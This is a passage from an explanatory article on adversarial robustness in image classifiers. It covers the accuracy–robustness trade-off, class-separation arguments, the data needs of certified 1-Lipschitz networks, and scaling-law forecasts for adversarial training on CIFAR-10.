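Both defences greatly reduced boundary error but raised clean error by 6 to 7 points. The TRADES loss has a term for each kind of error and a weight that sets the balance between them.

The decomposition holds for every classifier and allows both errors to be zero, so the TRADES paper uses a separate example to show that the two can conflict. Its inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of 50%. As in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict arises because the classes are too close together for the perturbation budget.

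Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020 that the classes in real image datasets are much farther apart. They measured distances between images with different labels in several standard datasets and found them larger than twice the usual budgets. If this holds for every image that could occur, so that images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, then a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at r. An image changed by r is within r of the original and more than r from every image of another class, so its class stays the same.

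This shows that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy if the separation holds. The measurements can't fully establish that it does, because they cover only the images in the datasets, and adding more images can only reduce the smallest distance. The proof also uses a classifier with access to every possible image. With only the training images, it would be an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which does badly on new photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the loss of accuracy on how networks train and generalise. Béthune and colleagues also blame training in the earlier argument about limited margins.

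### Why robust classifiers may need more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, it can be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert prove this with another constructed problem. Each input has several strong features, each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from their combination. Another feature equals the label times a tiny number δ.

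The sign of the tiny feature always gives the right label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. But an attacker who can change the input by up to δ can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to use the rule that maps the strong features to labels, since a small attack can't disguise those features. For 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 strong features, which have 65,536 combinations. The training set includes labels for at most 1,000 of them, or 1.5%, and any learner can do no better than chance on the rest. Averaged over the possible rules, its robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed to do better grows exponentially with the number of strong features.

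Real labels don't follow an arbitrary rule, so the theorem doesn't show how much data photographs require. But Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained had about 85% test accuracy. They also tested images with only the first 16 components and those after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, but a 1-Lipschitz network had only 35% certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains much useful information in directions along which the images vary so little that a small attack can overwrite it.

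They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points, although the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The trend continued beyond the original dataset in experiments with generated images. Extra computation without extra data helped much less.

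In these experiments, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without data augmentation had nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. This contradicts, for CIFAR-10, the earlier view that Lipschitz-bounded networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. Prach and Lampert (2023) expressed that view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also described the leading networks as more prone to underfitting than overfitting.

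The restricted architecture didn't prevent high clean accuracy either. Prach and Lampert used the same architecture to reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss, but no single training run achieved both. Model size still matters on larger datasets, since widening LipNeXt kept improving its certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### How far more computation could go

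Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how adversarial training improves with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. One of the formulas they fitted was

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. Lower-quality generated images increase E. With good images, the best use of a larger computing budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so a hundred times more computation should go into a network and a dataset each about ten times larger.

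The formula suggested that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. The largest run reached 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. MeanSparse later reached 75.3% with the same architecture.

The fitted laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% at ℓ∞ 8/255. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, close to a billion times as many as the largest run used. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures as well as more computation. Their exact forecast is uncertain because it extends the fitted curve far beyond the experiments.

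They also asked whether people could do better. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the attack doesn't account for all their mistakes. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images.

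Bartoldson and colleagues used these answers and GPT-4's to help judge 727 of the attacked images invalid, because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. This complicates the argument from class separation, because even if photographs of different classes are far apart, an attack within the usual budget can produce an image that people assign to another class. A classifier that agrees with them then counts as wrong in the benchmark. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.
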